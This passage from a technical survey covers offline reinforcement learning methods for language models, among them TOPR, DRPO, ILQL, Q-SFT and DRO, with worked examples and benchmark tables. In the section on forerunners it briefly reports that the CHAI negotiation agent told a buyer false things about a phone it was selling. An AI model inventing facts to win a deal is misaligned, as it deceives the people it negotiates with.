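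In the naive run on GSM8K, training collapsed even though the baseline of zero was below the overall mean reward, as about a third of the solutions in the data set were wrong. One likely reason is that the critical value differs between prompts. On any question that the model usually got wrong, the mean reward was negative, so the baseline was above it. Arnal and colleagues subtract each prompt's own mean reward to avoid this.

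Lei and colleagues tested asymmetric REINFORCE on their 8-billion-parameter model with responses 32 to 47 updates old. The method averaged 48.4 on the seven mathematics benchmarks, two points above GRPO but well below CISPO and MinPRO. They tried only one setting for the baseline, so it might have done better with tuning.

### Fading the penalty by current probability

Huo and colleagues propose a remedy that needs neither the behaviour policy's probabilities nor a careful balance between good and bad examples. They measure how remote a logged action is by its surprisal under the current policy, $D=-\log\pi_\theta(a|s)$. Their method, DRPO (dynamic remoteness-aware policy optimisation), leaves positive advantages alone and multiplies each negative one by

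$$\omega(D)=\exp\left(-\lambda\,\frac{\max(D-\tau,\,0)}{c}\right)$$

The penalty keeps its full strength up to the threshold $\tau$ and decays beyond it at a rate that $\lambda$ and $c$ control. The weight is recomputed at every update and treated as a constant when taking the gradient.

For a softmax policy, the formula simplifies to $\min\left(1,(\pi_\theta/p_0)^{\lambda/c}\right)$, where $p_0=e^{-\tau}$ is the probability at the threshold. If $p_0$ is 1% and $\lambda/c$ is 1, an action with a current probability of 0.1% gets a tenth of the full penalty. Replacing $p_0$ with the response's own logged probability gives TOPR's weight. The two methods therefore differ mainly in where the penalty starts to fade. In TOPR, it fades as soon as a response is less likely than when it was logged, while in DRPO it starts to fade at the same probability for every action.

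This difference makes DRPO usable on a log with no recorded probabilities, but a single fixed threshold doesn't suit whole responses. A 200-token response in which each token has a probability of 0.5 has a surprisal of 139 nats, so it would count as remote from the start under a threshold meant for individual tokens. The threshold has to apply to each token or account for length.

Multiplying all negative advantages by one constant is simpler, but the constant has to be small enough that the positive total exceeds the negative total, and the right value changes with the data. Huo and colleagues prove that fading works for any finite ratio of negative to positive weight when the policy outputs a normal distribution, as in robot control. The problem is worse for these policies because the push away from a bad action grows without limit as the policy moves farther from it. Huo and colleagues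 also prove that fading slows the fall in probability from exponential to polynomial for a softmax.

The theory assumes a frozen data set, fixed advantages and unlimited reuse, which is close to the offline setting. It describes stability, and a stable policy can still perform poorly. Huo and colleagues varied the strength of the negative updates in controlled experiments and found that a moderate push away from failures could raise the reward on held-out data.

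### How much old failures can teach

*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* argues that lowered baselines, KL penalties towards the behaviour policy and early stopping all stabilise training by at least partly ignoring failures. A baseline guarantees stability only if it is no higher than the worst reward, in which case no response has a negative weight.

Arnal and colleagues think that ignoring old failures does little harm, because a model is likely to repeat its own current mistakes but may never make those of another policy. Cao and colleagues offer the same intuition for the lower baseline.

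Evidence from both sides suggests that training on failures is useful. When the Llama model was trained with TOPR on right answers only, training was stable, but accuracy on GSM8K was substantially lower than when wrong answers were included. In Arnal and colleagues' own runs, performance improved as a higher baseline gave failures more weight, up to the point where training collapsed.

The best balance between right and wrong answers depends on how the method guards against collapse. In the TOPR experiments, accuracy peaked when right answers carried only 10–20% of the total weight, whether they made up 10% or 50% of the data. If rewards are ±1 and half the logged answers are right, a 15% share corresponds to a baseline of 0.7, far above the mean reward of zero. For the same data, Arnal and colleagues recommend a baseline of −0.1, which gives right answers 55% of the weight. TOPR can safely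 use heavier penalties because they fade as the wrong answers become less likely, whereas asymmetric REINFORCE applies them indefinitely.

Neither set of experiments establishes how useful another policy's failures are for training. Apart from the test with the 70B model's judgements, the failures came from an earlier version of the model being trained, so they were mistakes it had recently been likely to make. Many were also formatting errors, which are easy to unlearn. A log of responses written by people or by a very different model would test Arnal and colleagues' intuition more directly.

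TOPR also gives failed responses less weight on average as responses get longer. In the normal model of token ratios from the section on importance weights, the average truncated weight is 0.62 for responses of 100 tokens, 0.26 for 500 and 0.11 for 1,000. The TOPR experiments limited solutions to 512 tokens. On the much longer outputs of reasoning models, the method might come close to training on good responses alone.

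Too much emphasis on failures can harm training even with fresh samples. Decugis and colleagues trained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters online on 25,000 programming problems. Extra emphasis on failures sped up early learning, but the reward later declined and the models' answers became less varied. At 7 billion parameters, up to 90% of the change in the model's weights was in the output layer, and it remained largely confined to a single direction. Extra emphasis on successes instead made the policy's token choices less varied.

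### A collapse in detail: offline training of code models

Anand, Pachika and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, Efficiency and Collapse*, trained six code models on a fixed log without any of these safeguards. The log contained 8,321 Python submissions to 609 problems from CodeNet, a collection of programming contest submissions, and recorded the result of running each one. The reward was +1 for a program that passed all tests, −0.1 for one that failed a test, −0.5 for one that crashed or ran out of time, and −1 for one that did not compile.

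Anand and colleagues arranged the submissions in groups of four, each with at least one correct and one incorrect program. From each program's reward, they subtracted the average reward of the other three, then rescaled the results. For rewards of 1, −0.1, −0.5 and −1, this gives advantages of about 1.56, 0.07, −0.48 and −1.15. The program with reward −0.1 failed a test, but its advantage is slightly positive because the other three have a lower average reward. The four advantages always sum to zero, so the baseline equals Arnal and colleagues' critical value. The loss has no importance weight, clip or KL penalty.

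The models trained for ten epochs, or passes through the data. The table shows the share of problems each model solved at the first attempt on MBPP, a benchmark of simple Python tasks, at its best learning rate.

| Model | Before training | Best score | Epoch of best score | After ten epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 0.5B | 0% | 48% | 4 | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 13% | 54% | 2 | 0% |
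| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 64% | 79% | 1 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 56% | 57% | 5 | 57% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 3% | 34% | 4 | 11% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 0% | 9% | 1 | 0% |

In a ten-epoch run that took 35 minutes on one GPU, the smallest model scored 0, 17, 46 and 48% after the first four epochs, then 38, 9 and 0% after the next three. With the learning rate cut to a third, it peaked at 33% in the eighth epoch and still scored 23% at the end. At a fifteenth of the original rate, it never scored above zero. DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B didn't collapse at its best learning rate, but it barely improved, and at a higher rate it collapsed too.

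The models probably learned less about programming than the gains suggest. Before training, the 0.5B model tended to repeat the question and continue with unrelated words, so much of its improvement may have come from learning to answer with code. Fine-tuning on the correct submissions alone might have taught it to do so. Anand and colleagues also chose the best epoch and learning rate by the MBPP score itself, which can inflate the gains.

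To find the cause of the collapse, they tracked two quantities. The variance of the advantages stayed constant, because the grouping fixed it. The variance of the log-probabilities that the model gave to logged tokens ended below 0.12 in runs with learning rates of 10⁻⁶ or less, but reached 3,224 in a collapsed run of the 1.5B model and 4,095 in one of DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B. A variance of 3,224 means a standard deviation of 57, so the model had made some logged tokens practically impossible, which is what penalties that never fade would produce.

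Anand and colleagues also measured the gap between the highest logit at each position and the logit of the logged token. The gap started near zero, so the models initially favoured the tokens people had written. It then grew for both correct and incorrect programs, usually faster for incorrect ones, and a large gap for incorrect programs accompanied collapse. Anand and colleagues suggest that the model may stop learning from the incorrect programs at that point. The softmax formula implies a worse problem, that the gradients of these programs on the logits stay at full strength even when the model has nothing left to learn from them.

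Anand and colleagues propose stopping early when the log-probability variance and the logit gap indicate trouble, but they did not test a stopping rule. Such a rule would be hard to set because the variance rises both when the model is learning and when it is approaching collapse. In the most successful runs, the variance started low and rose as the model improved, while in runs where the model learned nothing, it stayed low. Testing the model on held-out problems after each epoch would be more direct, though it would require generating and running some programs.

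Some of the other remedies could also be applied to this log. Because people wrote the programs, TOPR would need substitute probabilities, perhaps from the starting model, but a lower baseline or DRPO's threshold would not.

Anand and colleagues also tried switching to different submissions for the same problems. The 0.5B model reached 42% after training on the original submissions and 46% after further training on the new ones. The logit gap returned to nearly zero when the data changed. The improvement is hard to interpret because the same model, at the same learning rate, had reached 48% on the original submissions in the main experiment.

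## Learning a value for every token: implicit language Q-learning

TOPR and asymmetric REINFORCE give every token in a response the same advantage. If a program fails because of one wrong line, training lowers the probability of all its lines. *Q-learning* instead estimates $Q(s,a)$, the value of token $a$ after prefix $s$, so training can penalise only the wrong line. It also suits conversations, where a good question may not help until several turns later.

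### Why the maximum fails on a log

Q-learning rests on the Bellman equation. The value of a token is its immediate reward plus the value of the best token that can follow it:

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

Here $s'$ is the new prefix, including the other speaker's reply if the token ended a turn. The discount factor $\gamma$, usually just below 1, makes later rewards count slightly less. For each logged token, training computes the right-hand side with the current network and moves $Q(s,a)$ towards the result.

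The maximum runs over the whole vocabulary, about 50,000 tokens for GPT-2, but the log records what happened after only one or a few of them. The network extrapolates the values of the rest, and the maximum picks out the overestimates, like the score of 4 for the unlogged response B. Suppose all 50,000 tokens have the same true value and the errors in their estimates are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest estimate is then about 0.42 too high on average. The target for the previous token includes this excess, and each step further back adds another. With $\gamma=0.99$, the first token of a 100-token response is overvalued by about 27, even if no response earns more than 1.

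SARSA avoids this by replacing the maximum with the value of the token that came next in the log. The network then learns the average value of the behaviour policy's continuations. A policy that picks tokens by these values improves on the behaviour policy by a single step, because it chooses each token as if the behaviour policy would write the rest.

*Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning* (Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the drawback with film reviews. Suppose that reviews starting with "The movie was" are all mildly positive and get a reward of 1. Of the reviews starting with "The movie wasn't", 80% are negative and get 0, while 20% are glowing and get 2. The average reward after "wasn't" is 0.4, so a single-step method chooses "was". But a model that writes the whole review could choose "wasn't", continue with the glowing version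 and get 2.

### An expectile instead of a maximum

Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, approximate the maximum over logged actions without ever computing the value of an unlogged one. They use an *expectile*, a kind of lopsided average. The expectile of a set of numbers $x$ at level $\tau$ is the $m$ that minimises the average of

$$L_2^\tau(x-m)=\begin{cases}\tau\,(x-m)^2 & \text{if } x\ge m\\ (1-\tau)\,(x-m)^2 & \text{if } x<m\end{cases}$$

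At $\tau=0.5$, $m$ is the ordinary mean. At $\tau=0.9$, numbers above $m$ count nine times as much as numbers below it, which pulls $m$ upwards. For the reviews that start with "wasn't", the upward and downward pulls balance when $0.9\times0.2\times(2-m)=0.1\times0.8\times m$, which gives $m=1.38$. This is more than the 1 for "was", so the model now makes the better choice.

In the three-response example, the value of the prompt rises with the expectile:

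| Expectile level | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.99 | True maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the prompt | 0.90 | 1.13 | 1.58 | 1.95 | 2 |

The expectile also depends on how often the best response occurs, so a rare success raises it only slightly. If C made up 1% of the log, with 60% A and 39% B, the 0.9 expectile would be 0.95.

Kostrikov and colleagues prove that the expectile approaches the highest logged value as $\tau$ approaches 1, but note that it also gets harder to fit. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) reports that setting $\tau$ too high cut the method's total return by 16.2% in one set of tests.

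Implicit Q-learning (IQL) trains two functions with separate losses:

$$L_V=\mathbb{E}\left[L_2^\tau\left(\hat Q(s,a)-V(s)\right)\right],\qquad L_Q=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(r+\gamma V(s')-Q(s,a)\right)^2\right]$$

where $\hat Q$ is a slowly updated copy of $Q$. Applying the expectile directly to $r+\gamma Q(s',a')$ would be simpler, but it would confuse good choices with good luck. Suppose a question to a user leads to a reward of 2 in 20% of conversations and 0 in the rest, depending only on the user's mood. The numbers are the same as for "wasn't", but here the model can't choose the outcome, so the question is worth 0.4, not 1.38. The squared error in $L_Q$ averages over luck, and the expectile in $L_V$ applies only to the model's own choices.

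Kostrikov and colleagues tested IQL on simulated robots. On walking and running tasks, whose logs contain many nearly optimal attempts, IQL averaged 77 points and a single-step method averaged 76. On maze tasks, where the robot had to combine parts of different failed routes, IQL averaged 63 points and the single-step method averaged 21.

This kind of combination is harder with text because most long prefixes occur only once in a log. Each of these prefixes has only one logged next token, and the expectile of a single number is that number at any level. IQL can improve on such a log only if the network generalizes across similar prefixes, so that what followed one prefix affects the estimated value of another.

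### The parts of ILQL

Implicit language Q-learning (ILQL) is Snell and colleagues' version of IQL for language models. It treats each token as an action and computes values from the whole conversation so far, because the last sentence alone rarely shows what the other speaker knows or wants. The value model is a transformer with three small networks, called heads, on top. Two estimate $Q$ and one estimates $V$. Several other components keep the value estimates from diverging.

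**Two Q heads.** Implicit language Q-learning trains two Q heads that start from different random weights, and $\hat Q$ is the lower of their two estimates. A token that one head overvalues therefore gets too high a value only if the other head overvalues it too. If the heads' errors are independent and normal, the lower estimate is on average about 0.56 standard deviations too low. The heads share a transformer, so their errors are probably correlated, which makes the protection weaker.

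**Slow target network.** $Q$ and $V$ learn from each other, so an error in one can spread to the other. The target network, a copy of $Q$ that supplies $\hat Q$, slows this feedback and gives the errors time to average out. Each update moves it only 0.5% of the way towards the current weights, so it takes about 140 updates to cover half the distance.

The expectile keeps unlogged tokens out of the training targets, but the model still chooses among all tokens when it writes, so implicit language Q-learning adds a conservative term. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) introduced this kind of term, which penalizes high Q-values and raises the values of logged actions. The Bellman loss holds the logged actions near their targets, so the penalty mostly lowers the others. Levine and colleagues note that the penalty alone tends to make the values much too low.

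In ILQL this becomes

$$-\alpha\log\frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{Q(s,a')}}$$

for each logged token $a$. It is the usual cross-entropy loss for training a language model, with Q-values in place of logits.

The weight $\alpha$ also affects the values of logged tokens. Suppose two tokens are equally good, but one follows a prefix 90% of the time and the other 10%. Setting the gradient of the combined loss to zero at $\alpha=1$ gives the common token a Q-value about 0.97 higher than the rare one's. At $\alpha=0.0001$ the gap is only 0.0002. So with a large $\alpha$, the Q-values partly measure how often people wrote a token. Snell and colleagues say the exact weight matters little, but they tuned it by hand and used values from 0.0001 to 1 on different tasks.

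**Decoding.** ILQL never trains a policy on the values. At each step it takes the log-probabilities from an ordinary supervised model $\pi_\beta$, trained to imitate the log, and adds the advantage:

$$\pi(a|s)\propto\pi_\beta(a|s)\,e^{\beta(Q(s,a)-V(s))}$$

Here $\beta$ multiplies the values, so a larger $\beta$ makes the policy greedier, the opposite of its effect as a KL coefficient. The supervised model keeps the probability low for tokens that were rare in the logged data, whose Q-values are the least reliable. Subtracting $V(s)$ doesn't change the probabilities, because $V(s)$ is the same for every token.

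In the three-response example, at $\tau=0.9$ and without discounting, the first token that A and B share has a value of 0.94, and C's first token has a value of 2. The probability of starting C rises from 0.2 to 0.42 at $\beta=1$ and to 0.95 at $\beta=4$. Users can change $\beta$ after training, whereas the weighted methods need a new training run for each temperature.

### Two forerunners

Jaques and colleagues developed an offline method for dialogue in work published between 2017 and 2020, which Snell and colleagues adapted to transformers for comparison. It moves the value of each logged token towards

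$$\frac{r(s,a)}{c}+\log\pi_\beta(a|s)+\gamma\log\sum_{a'}e^{Q(s',a')}$$

This is the KL-penalised objective applied token by token, with $c$ as the KL coefficient. The second term lowers the value of tokens to which the supervised model assigns low probability, and the third is a soft version of the maximum. But the sum still covers the whole vocabulary, including tokens whose values the logged data can't be used to check. Training also requires the supervised model's probabilities, so errors in that model affect the values.

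*CHAI* (Verma, Fu and colleagues, 2022) treats a whole utterance as one action. Its agent plays the seller in negotiations based on Craigslist advertisements. A fine-tuned GPT-2 proposes five replies, which are combined with five possible prices. A value network scores each combination, and the agent samples one according to the scores. During training, the maximum over actions is also restricted to the language model's proposals, so it excludes strings that nobody would write.

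Against five simulated buyers, the basic version closed 82% of its deals and earned 0.65 of the list price on average, counting failed deals as zero. The language model alone closed 33% and earned 0.21. Adding a conservative penalty to the basic version raised its results to 89% and 0.67, and a penalty that kept prices close to those in the log gave 80% and 0.65. Verma and colleagues conclude that the choice of penalty matters much less than having a language model propose the replies.

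They also point out that nothing in the reward makes the agent truthful. In one conversation about a second-hand phone, the agent told the buyer it had bought the phone new and used it for only a month, neither of which was in the advertisement.

### The yes/no experiment

Snell and colleagues' main comparison uses Visual Dialogue, in which the agent asks questions about an image it cannot see and a simulated partner answers. The agent loses one point for each turn until a separate model can pick out the image well enough from the conversation. In the "yes/no" version, it also loses two points whenever the partner answers with exactly "yes" or "no". The people in the logged conversations asked many questions that got these answers, so imitating them is a poor way to earn this reward.

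All the methods used GPT-2 small, which has about 120 million parameters. The spread in the table is the standard deviation of each method's scores across the settings that Snell and colleagues tried for it.

| Method | Best score | Spread across settings |
|---|---|---|
| ILQL | −5.57 | 0.46 |
| CHAI | −5.57 | 1.11 |
| Single-step values | −5.91 | 0.35 |
| Reward conditioning | −6.70 | 1.15 |
| Conservative Q-learning, per token | −7.32 | 1.98 |
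| Filtered fine-tuning | −7.48 | 0.72 |
| KL-controlled Q-learning | −10.05 | 0.60 |
| Plain fine-tuning | −10.85 | – |

Most of the gain from learning values here comes from the first step. Single-step values score almost five points higher than plain fine-tuning, and ILQL adds only 0.34. The single-step and ILQL scores each have an error margin of about 0.13, and Snell and colleagues picked ILQL's best from three times as many settings. The difference between them is clearer under a stricter reward that also penalises evasive answers such as "I can't tell", where ILQL scored −6.57 and single-step values −7.63. On the original reward, for which the logged data was already close to optimal, plain fine-tuning scored −5.25 and ILQL −5.21.

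Conservative Q-learning uses the same penalty as ILQL but takes an ordinary maximum over all tokens. Its results depended heavily on the penalty's weight, with best scores of −10.08 at a weight of 0.1, −7.32 at 1 and −11.76 at 10. Using an expectile instead of the maximum seems to make ILQL much less sensitive to this weight.

KL-controlled Q-learning often produced incomprehensible text. Snell and colleagues found it highly unstable and allow that more careful tuning might have helped.

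CHAI matched ILQL's best score but took 12 seconds per dialogue, versus 5 for ILQL. It also needed more than 30 hours of preparation to generate alternatives to every logged utterance. A version of ILQL that scored whole utterances reached −5.89 and took 22 seconds per dialogue.

### Where the instability came from

Snell and colleagues found that training a separate policy by advantage-weighted regression, as IQL does, was unstable, so they introduced decoding from the values instead. Anand and colleagues understood them to have found nearly the opposite, that extracting a policy from the value head at inference causes instability, and chose a policy gradient for their code models partly for that reason.

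On the yes/no task, advantage weighting with the best ILQL value function scored −5.96 at an inverse temperature of 4, but −11.75 at 8 and −12.11 at 16. The standard deviation across these settings was 2.82, compared with 0.46 for ILQL's decoding. Snell and colleagues suspect that the weights made the gradients too noisy, much as Peng and colleagues had found before they capped their weights. Kostrikov and colleagues used a cap of 100 in their robot experiments, and a cap might have helped here too. GOLD's weighting was more stable, with a standard deviation of 0.61, but its best score was only −7.58.

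Anand and colleagues' account has some basis. In early experiments, Snell and colleagues found that decoding from the Q-values without the supervised model required careful tuning of the conservative weight. Their final results show the same sensitivity. On the yes/no task, ILQL's best score of −5.57 came from always picking the token with the highest Q-value. On the word game Wordle, the same rule scored −6.00, the worst possible result, at every expectile level.

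The conservative weight was 1 in the first case and 0.0001 in the second, which probably explains the difference. At a weight of 1, the Q head learns from the cross-entropy term which tokens are plausible, so it doesn't need the supervised model. At 0.0001, it learns almost nothing from that term about unlogged tokens.

### Wordle and Reddit comments

In Wordle, the player has six attempts to guess a five-letter word and learns after each guess which letters are right. The agent loses one point per wrong guess. Snell and colleagues used about 215,000 games posted on Twitter. The posts showed only the coloured feedback, so the researchers filled in words that fitted it. ILQL scored −2.13, compared with −2.23 for single-step values, −2.38 for filtered fine-tuning and −2.61 for plain fine-tuning, with error margins of about 0.03. A hand-written strategy that always picks the most informative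 word scored −1.75.

The ILQL paper also includes an artificial log of games, built to show where several steps of improvement matter. It contained a few games by a strong player and many by a player who copied the strong player's first two guesses and then just repeated them. Because most of the games were the second player's, those openings usually led to a loss. ILQL gave the higher value to the strong player's moves more often than single-step values did.

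The toxicity experiment used four million Reddit comments. An automatic filter gave a reward of 0 to harmless comments, −5 to moderately toxic ones and −10 to toxic ones. ILQL and single-step values both averaged 0, the highest possible reward, while fine-tuning on harmless comments alone averaged −0.74. Human raters likewise judged none of 164 ILQL comments toxic, compared with 12 of 158 from the model fine-tuned on harmless comments.

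The perfect scores came at a high price in variety, which Snell and colleagues measured by the entropy of the replies.

| Method | Toxicity reward | Entropy, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | −3.51 | 138 |
| Fine-tuning on harmless comments | −0.74 | 81 |
| ILQL, $\beta=4$ | −0.47 | 151 |
| ILQL, $\beta=8$ | −0.12 | 79 |
| ILQL, $\beta=32$ | 0.00 | 2 |
| Single-step values, $\beta=8$ | −0.07 | 38 |
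| Single-step values, $\beta=32$ | 0.00 | 0.03 |

An entropy of 2 nats corresponds to a choice among about seven equally likely replies. The result at $\beta=8$ is more impressive, because ILQL's replies were about as varied as the filtered model's and much less toxic. The single-step method achieved a similar balance, which isn't surprising, since ILQL's expectile level on this task was 0.6, close to the single-step method's 0.5.

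Snell and colleagues attribute ILQL's advantage over filtering to noise in the labels. A filter keeps any borderline comment that happened to get a good label, and the model is then trained to imitate it. A value function averages over similar comments, so it reflects their risk. To check this explanation, they randomly relabelled the moderately toxic comments as harmless or toxic. The filtered model's score fell to −1.61, while ILQL still reached 0.

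ILQL takes a lot of compute, however, because it needs three transformers in training (the supervised model, the value model and its slow copy) and two to generate text. Training took about twice as long as ordinary fine-tuning, although no run exceeded three days on one GPU. For a deployed model, running a second network for every token is a larger burden than the extra training.

### Values as token probabilities, and larger models

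Later results with larger models are less favourable to ILQL. Hong, Dragan and Levine (2024), in *Q-SFT*, cite two evaluations from 2023 in which Q-learning often did worse than supervised fine-tuning on language tasks. They suggest two reasons. First, the value heads start from random weights, so they use the pretrained model's internal features but discard its next-token predictions. Second, regression towards moving targets is known to work poorly in large networks.

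Their method, Q-SFT, has no value heads and stores the values in the token probabilities themselves. It assumes that total rewards lie between 0 and 1. For a logged token with target value $w$, the loss is a cross-entropy that gives that token a weight of $w$ and spreads the remaining $1-w$ evenly over the rest of the vocabulary. The model's probability $p(a|s)$ then settles near $w\,\pi_\beta(a|s)$, and dividing by $\pi_\beta$ recovers the value for the next Bellman target:

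$$w=r+\gamma\max_{a'}\frac{p(a'|s')}{\pi_\beta(a'|s')}$$

Hong and colleagues prove that, for all but the least valuable tokens, $p$ lies between $\pi_\beta Q^*$ and $Q^*$, where $Q^*$ is the optimal value. The method is therefore conservative without a separate penalty. To generate text, it multiplies the supervised model's probabilities by $e^{\beta p}$.

This design has two weak points. The first is that it divides by the supervised model's probability, which can be very small. With 50,000 tokens and $w=0.5$, each of the other tokens has a target probability of about 0.00001. If the supervised model gives one of them a probability of 0.0000001, its ratio is 100, although no value can exceed 1. An implementation presumably has to limit the ratio or restrict the maximum to plausible tokens.

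$p$ also mixes a token's value with its frequency. A token with a value of 1 that makes up 1% of the log has $p\approx0.01$, while a token with a value of 0.1 that makes up 90% has $p\approx0.09$. Increasing $\beta$ then favours the worse token.

Hong and colleagues nevertheless report good results. For the text games they used GPT-2 medium, which has 345 million parameters. For ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, they used LLaVA-1.6, a much larger model that also processes images.

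| Task | Fine-tuning | ILQL | Q-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (average return) | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Wordle (average return) | −3.81 | −2.08 | −2.11 |
| Twenty Questions (average return) | −17.3 | −14.2 | −13.1 |
| ALFWorld (success rate, mean of six task types) | 13.7% | 9.5% | 22.0% |

ILQL did as well as Q-SFT on Wordle, where both methods started from random weights and so had no pretrained knowledge to lose. On ALFWorld, with the largest model, ILQL did worse than plain fine-tuning. These results fit Hong and colleagues' explanation, though the difference between the tasks could also be responsible.

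They tested the effect of model size more directly on Twenty Questions, using a tenth of the data. Q-SFT's lead over ILQL was significant with the larger models. But the largest, GPT-2 XL, has 1.5 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Q-SFT also doesn't reduce the number of networks. It still trains a supervised model, a value model and a slowly updated copy of the value model, and it uses the first two to generate text.

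Researchers still use ILQL for agents that act over many turns. *Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses it as one of two offline methods. The other, simpler method trains a Q head to predict the discounted sum of the rewards that actually followed each action. Both methods choose actions in proportion to the exponentiated values and leave out the supervised model's probabilities, which the original ILQL included.

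*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents* (2026) keeps the expectile idea but estimates values for whole utterances, so it never needs to take a maximum over the vocabulary. It then trains the policy by exponential advantage weighting, which Snell and colleagues had found unstable and replaced.

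## Fitting the policy to the regularised optimum by regression

Q-learning for text first learns values and then has to turn them into a policy, and the second step caused much of its instability. The KL-penalised objective allows a shorter path. At its optimum, reward minus $\beta$ times the log-ratio equals the soft value $V^*(x)$ for every response. A method can therefore fit the policy's log-ratio to the rewards by least squares:

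$$L(\pi,V)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\left[\left(r(x,y)-V(x)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right)^2\right]$$

Here $\mu$ is the behaviour policy, and the expression inside the round brackets is the *residual*. In the three-response example with $\beta=1$, the optimal policy and $V=1.143$ make the residual zero for each of A, B and C, so the average is zero whether the log is 50% A, 30% B and 20% C or 80% A, 15% B and 5% C. The loss can be computed without the behaviour policy's probabilities, so it also works on logs that don't include them.

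Each gradient step changes a logged response's log-probability in proportion to its residual. With $V=1.143$ and the policy still at the reference, the residual of B is −1.143, so training makes B less likely. This effect weakens as B's probability falls and vanishes at the optimal value of 0.096. If the probability falls too far, to 0.003, the residual is +3.46 and training makes B more likely again. REINFORCE without importance weights has no such correction.

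### What the log has to contain

Richemond and colleagues prove that the pair $(\pi^*,V^*)$ is the only minimiser if the behaviour policy and the reference policy can produce exactly the same responses. A real log never comes close to containing them all. If the log holds only A and C, every row of this table has a loss of exactly zero:

| Value $V$ | A | B (not in the log) | C | Expected reward |
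|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.043 | 0.479 | 0 | 0.521 | 1.52 |
| 1.143 | 0.433 | 0.096 | 0.471 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 0.184 | 0.616 | 0.200 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.068 | 0.859 | 0.074 | 0.21 |

The loss fixes the ratio between the probabilities of A and C but does not determine how much probability goes to other responses. A higher value estimate lowers the probability of both logged responses, and the lost probability goes to B.

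If a log has only one response per prompt, the loss is also zero when $V(x)$ equals the reward of that response and the policy hasn't moved from the reference. The method works on such a log only if the value network can't memorise individual prompts and has to predict a typical value for similar ones.

### DRO: single ratings and a learned value

Richemond and colleagues designed direct reward optimisation (DRO) for logs in which each response has its own rating, such as a thumbs-up click. Their main version, DRO-V, trains a policy and a value network together on the squared loss.

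The value acts as a baseline and, as in asymmetric REINFORCE, it affects the final policy. Suppose the reference policy generated the logged data, $\beta$ is 1, and the value is held fixed while the policy trains to the minimum loss. If the value is wrong, the policy can't make every residual zero, because its probabilities must sum to one.

| Fixed value | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 (0.5 too low) | 0.490 | 0.133 | 0.376 |
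| 0.90 (the mean reward) | 0.469 | 0.114 | 0.417 |
| 1.14 (correct) | 0.433 | 0.096 | 0.471 |
| 1.64 (0.5 too high) | 0.307 | 0.061 | 0.632 |

A value that is too low keeps the policy closer to the log, and one that is too high makes it greedier. Richemond and colleagues bound the resulting error in the policy's log-probabilities. The bound is proportional to the value error divided by $\beta$ and is largest when the policy makes some response much more likely than the log does.

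They tested DRO-V by training T5 models of 770 million and 3 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of prompts and scored responses. They scaled the rewards to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 and set $\beta$ to 1. PaLM 2, a Google language model, judged pairs of answers.

The main baseline was KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation), an earlier method that also learns from single rated responses. KTO treats the normaliser $Z$ as equal for all prompts in a batch. DRO-V won 63.4% of comparisons with KTO at the smaller model size and 57.5% at the larger. At the larger size, DRO-V won 81.5% of comparisons with the starting model, and KTO won 78.2%.

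KTO had less information to learn from than DRO-V in this comparison. KTO needs good and bad labels, so Richemond and colleagues labelled a response good if its reward was above the batch average, while DRO-V trained on the rewards themselves. If the data contained only thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, both methods would have the same information, and DRO-V's lead might be smaller. Richemond and colleagues did search over three values of $\beta$ for KTO, and they acknowledge that their study covers few tasks and small models.

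Their ablations on the smaller model show how much the value network matters:

| Setting | Wins against the starting model |
|---|---|
| $\beta=0.1$ | 70.5% |
| $\beta=1$ | 78.9% |
| $\beta=5$ | 76.6% |
| Shorter run: two networks, several values per batch | 76.6% |
| Shorter run: two networks, one value per batch | 72.1% |
| Shorter run: one shared network, several values per batch | 55.5% |
| Shorter run: one shared network, one value per batch | 57.6% |

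Sharing one network between policy and value removed most of the gain, so DRO-V has to train a second full-sized network. Using a single value for the whole batch lowered the win rate by only 4.5 points. This may have worked because the soft value didn't vary much between prompts, and it might do worse on a log that mixes easy and hard questions. The value network's learning rate had little effect, with win rates staying between 76.8% and 79.1% over a fiftyfold range.

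DRO-V also multiplies the policy's gradient by $1/\beta$, because the raw gradient shrinks with $\beta$. At the default setting of 1 this changes nothing.

### Replacing the value network with a group mean

If the log has several responses to the same prompt, the value network is unnecessary. For a fixed policy, the value that minimises the squared loss is the average of $r-\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the logged responses. Substituting this average turns the loss into half a variance:

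$$L(\pi)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\mu}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right]$$

In the example, the variance is 0.49 when the policy equals the reference and zero at the optimum, where all three responses have the value 1.143. With two responses per prompt, the loss compares their difference in reward with their difference in log-ratio. Richemond and colleagues point out that replacing the reward difference with a preference label gives IPO, one of the methods for preference pairs.

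Cao and colleagues show that the gradient of this variance is, up to a constant, the REINFORCE gradient with the group mean as baseline, except that the KL term enters both the reward and the baseline. GRPO is closely related. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* adds that on the first step from the reference policy, all log-ratios are zero, so the variance update and the plain REINFORCE update coincide. They diverge as the policy moves away from the reference. On the log with 80% A, 15% B and 5% C, plain REINFORCE with a mean baseline ends up always writing the mediocre response A. Because all three responses are in the log, the variance loss has its minimum at the same policy as before, which gives C a probability of 0.471.

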